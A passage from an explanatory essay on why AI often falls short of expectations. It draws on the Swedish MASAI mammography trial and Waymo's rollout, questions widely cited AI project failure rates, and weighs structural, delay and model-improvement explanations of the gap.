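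The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just below the allowed increase. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presented the difference as a 12% reduction achieved by the AI. A hospital that plans for that reduction might not get it, even if the AI does everything the trial established.

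Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist, praised the trial's size and real-world setting in comments to Science Media Centre Spain. He also pointed out that it covered one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists were fairly experienced. A clinic with different machines or less experienced staff would need to check whether it gets the same results.

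### What the two successes have in common

Waymo and the Swedish researchers each limited AI to one specific task. Waymo's software drives taxis in certain cities, and Transpara scores screening mammograms. Both groups could therefore list the relevant conditions and decide in advance what would count as success, which nobody can do for everything people ask a chatbot.

They also introduced the systems in stages. According to the IIHS, Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. MASAI included a safety check after 80,000 women, which required more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued. A moderately harmful system would also have passed, so the check mainly protected women against severely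 harmful ones.

Finally, people kept measuring both systems in real use and compared the results with what would have happened without them. Measurement matters here because Transpara is a neural network and Waymo's software relies heavily on machine learning, so neither can be checked by reading its rules. Their results suggest that an organisation can manage with a system it can't fully inspect if the use stays the same and somebody counts the outcomes.

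These two cases were picked for their success, so they can't show how often AI meets expectations. Companies with good results also have more reason to publish them. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other driverless-car companies did not release their mileage. The two cases still show that AI doesn't always widen the gap. They are much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which are not limited to one use.

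### Comparing AI with older automation

A direct test would compare old and new automation on the same task. Mammography allows something close to this, because American clinics had used computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas, since the late 1990s. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms from about 324,000 women and found that radiologists were no more accurate with that software than without it. On this task, the newer AI seems to have come closer to its expected performance. But Lehman's study was not a randomised trial, and its radiologists worked in a different country and screening system, so the comparison is only suggestive.

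The best-known comparison covers AI projects of all kinds and favours the opposite conclusion. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, stated that "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail". The report added that this was twice the failure rate of corporate IT projects without AI. The quotation is taken from *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post about the report.

RAND did not measure a failure rate, although many people cite these figures as its findings. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, the 80% comes from other research that RAND cites.

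The most likely sources are two earlier articles. In *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Bojinov (2023) wrote that some estimates put the failure rate "as high as 80%", almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier. He gave no source for either number. In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, Kahn (2022) reported that business leaders in recent surveys had put the rate between 83% and 92%. He did not name the surveys, and his article profiled a chief executive who sells software for making AI projects succeed.

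The resemblance is close, but it does not prove that RAND relied on these articles. If it did, it strengthened their comparison by changing "almost double" to "twice" and IT projects from a decade earlier to IT projects in general. Either way, the published sources trace back to estimates with no stated method, so the claim that AI projects fail twice as often is unproven.

Even an accurate failure rate would be hard to interpret, because projects differ in what they attempt. A company that tries ten uses of AI at little cost and keeps the best two has a failure rate of 80% but may be very pleased with the result, while a company that fails to replace its payroll system is in serious trouble. If firms treat AI projects as experiments more often than they do other IT projects, more AI projects will end early even if the gap between expectation and result is no larger.

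A project can also fail when the software works. Bojinov led a team at LinkedIn that built an AI tool for analysing data. In early tests, it cut the time for an analysis from days to a few hours, but few people used it after the launch. Potential users did not understand how the tool worked and worried about who would take the blame for a wrong conclusion.

RAND's interviews are better evidence about how projects fail than about how often they fail. Some of the causes, such as managers asking for the wrong thing, would ruin any IT project. Others are more typical of machine learning. In one of RAND's examples, which ITPro quotes, an online shop had recorded which links its customers clicked but not which other items were on the screen, so a model trained on those records could not learn what customers had seen and passed over.

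A more recent claim, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, is a misreading of a report published under MIT's name. The podcast host Robert Wiblin points out that 60% of the organisations surveyed had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into use. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter had put a tool into use, and some of the rest may still have been testing one. Wiblin also considers the study very weak, so even the corrected figure is unreliable.

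### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

Several organisations keep databases of harm caused by AI, and a rising count can look like proof that the gap is widening. But the count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

Suppose people use AI ten times as much as before, each use is half as likely to go wrong, and journalists notice twice the share of failures. The database will grow tenfold, even though the AI has become twice as safe to use.

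Crash reports for driverless cars show how difficult this is to correct even when the law requires companies to report. The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to have reported to the police. One of the reported crashes was a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. Regulators have since raised the damage threshold for reporting, so the number of reports could fall without any change in how the cars drive.

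Failure rates are harder to estimate from general AI incident databases, which rely largely on news reports and volunteers and have no measure of use, such as mileage, to divide incidents by. These databases also have no counterpart for older automation, so when a conventional payroll program underpays a thousand workers, the error isn't recorded in a comparable database.

The databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that a designer should guard against, which is how Raji and colleagues used one.

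### Is the gap permanent, temporary or already closing?

Without a good direct comparison, people disagree about what the existing gaps mean. Some researchers think the gap results from how people build and use technology, and would remain even if products improved. Woods argues that organisations use each improvement to attempt more, which exposes the system to conditions nobody has tested. Dobbe holds that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, so nobody can build it into a general-purpose model. Cummings doubts that collecting more examples can prepare a model for situations the examples leave out.

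If they are right, the gap should keep reappearing in the hardest work that people give to the newest systems. No current model met Epoch's standard for its own staff, even after Epoch had automated some of its charts, which fits this prediction. But the structural view risks explaining every outcome, because its supporters can blame the structure when a gap persists and credit the organisation's extra work when one closes, as Waymo's did. The view is testable only if its supporters predict that a better model alone will not close the gap for long.

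Others think that much of the gap is a delay while organisations adapt. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described one form of this in 2021 as the "productivity J-curve". A powerful new technology pays off only after companies retrain staff and redesign their work. This takes paid hours, but accountants don't count better ways of working as output. Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises, tracing a J.

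Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The company buys an AI system and moves 10 of them into redesigning the work, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity has dropped by 10%, although the 10 employees are building something valuable. When they return, the new methods let each employee produce 1.2 units, and output reaches 120. Measured productivity has now risen 33% from its low point, but the real improvement over the original method is 20%. The measure therefore understates the technology's benefit during the redesign and overstates productivity growth afterward.

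Brynjolfsson and colleagues supported the idea with data on earlier technologies. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures once they counted this kind of hidden investment, much of it connected with software. Their estimate shows that the effect can be large, but not that AI will follow the same path. At first, a company's accounts look the same whether it is in the dip of a J-curve or has bought a useless product.

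Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will matter more for its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This chasm is separate from the delay in adapting to AI, because more time to adapt would not make a model better at open-ended work.

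On the most optimistic reading, better models are closing the gap by themselves. AI agents' success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, and courts are finding fewer invented citations. Epic's second sepsis model came much closer to its advertised performance than the first did, although the hospitals had also tuned it on their own patients.

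Better performance narrows the gap only if expectations rise by less than performance does. Suppose a client expected agents to complete 10% of such projects when they could complete 2.5%. After a year of impressive news, the client expects 40%, and the agents can complete 15.8%. The gap has grown from 7.5 to 24.2 percentage points, even though the agents' completion rate is about six times as high.

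The three readings make different predictions about what would happen if an organisation changed one thing at a time.

| Reading | The organisation gets a better model but works as before | The organisation keeps its model and spends two years adapting |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is structural | It shrinks on old tasks and reopens on new ones | It shrinks while the use stays fixed |
| The gap is a delay | It changes little at first | It shrinks steadily |
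| Better models are closing it | It shrinks | It changes little |

Most real cases can't be used to test these predictions against each other because the organisation changed its technology and its way of working at the same time. Waymo improved its software while it learned how to run a taxi service, and the Swedish clinics installed Transpara and reorganised who reads which mammograms on the same day. The Remote Labor Index makes it easier to isolate the effect of better models, since no employer adapts to the agents between one test and the next, and its results suggest that better models do narrow the gap. But even in the best result, more than four in five projects fall below a professional standard.

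The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of finance chiefs could help test whether delay explains why they claimed a larger gain for 2025 than the 0.6% their other answers implied. If it does, their answers about what happened in 2026 should imply a gain close to the 1.8% they forecast. A gain still near 0.6% would suggest that they had been too optimistic, but a rise could also come from the better models released that year.

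To separate the two causes, researchers could give some hospitals or companies a newer model, others help with reorganising their work, a third group both, and a fourth neither. They would have to record everyone's expectations beforehand to measure the gap as well as performance.
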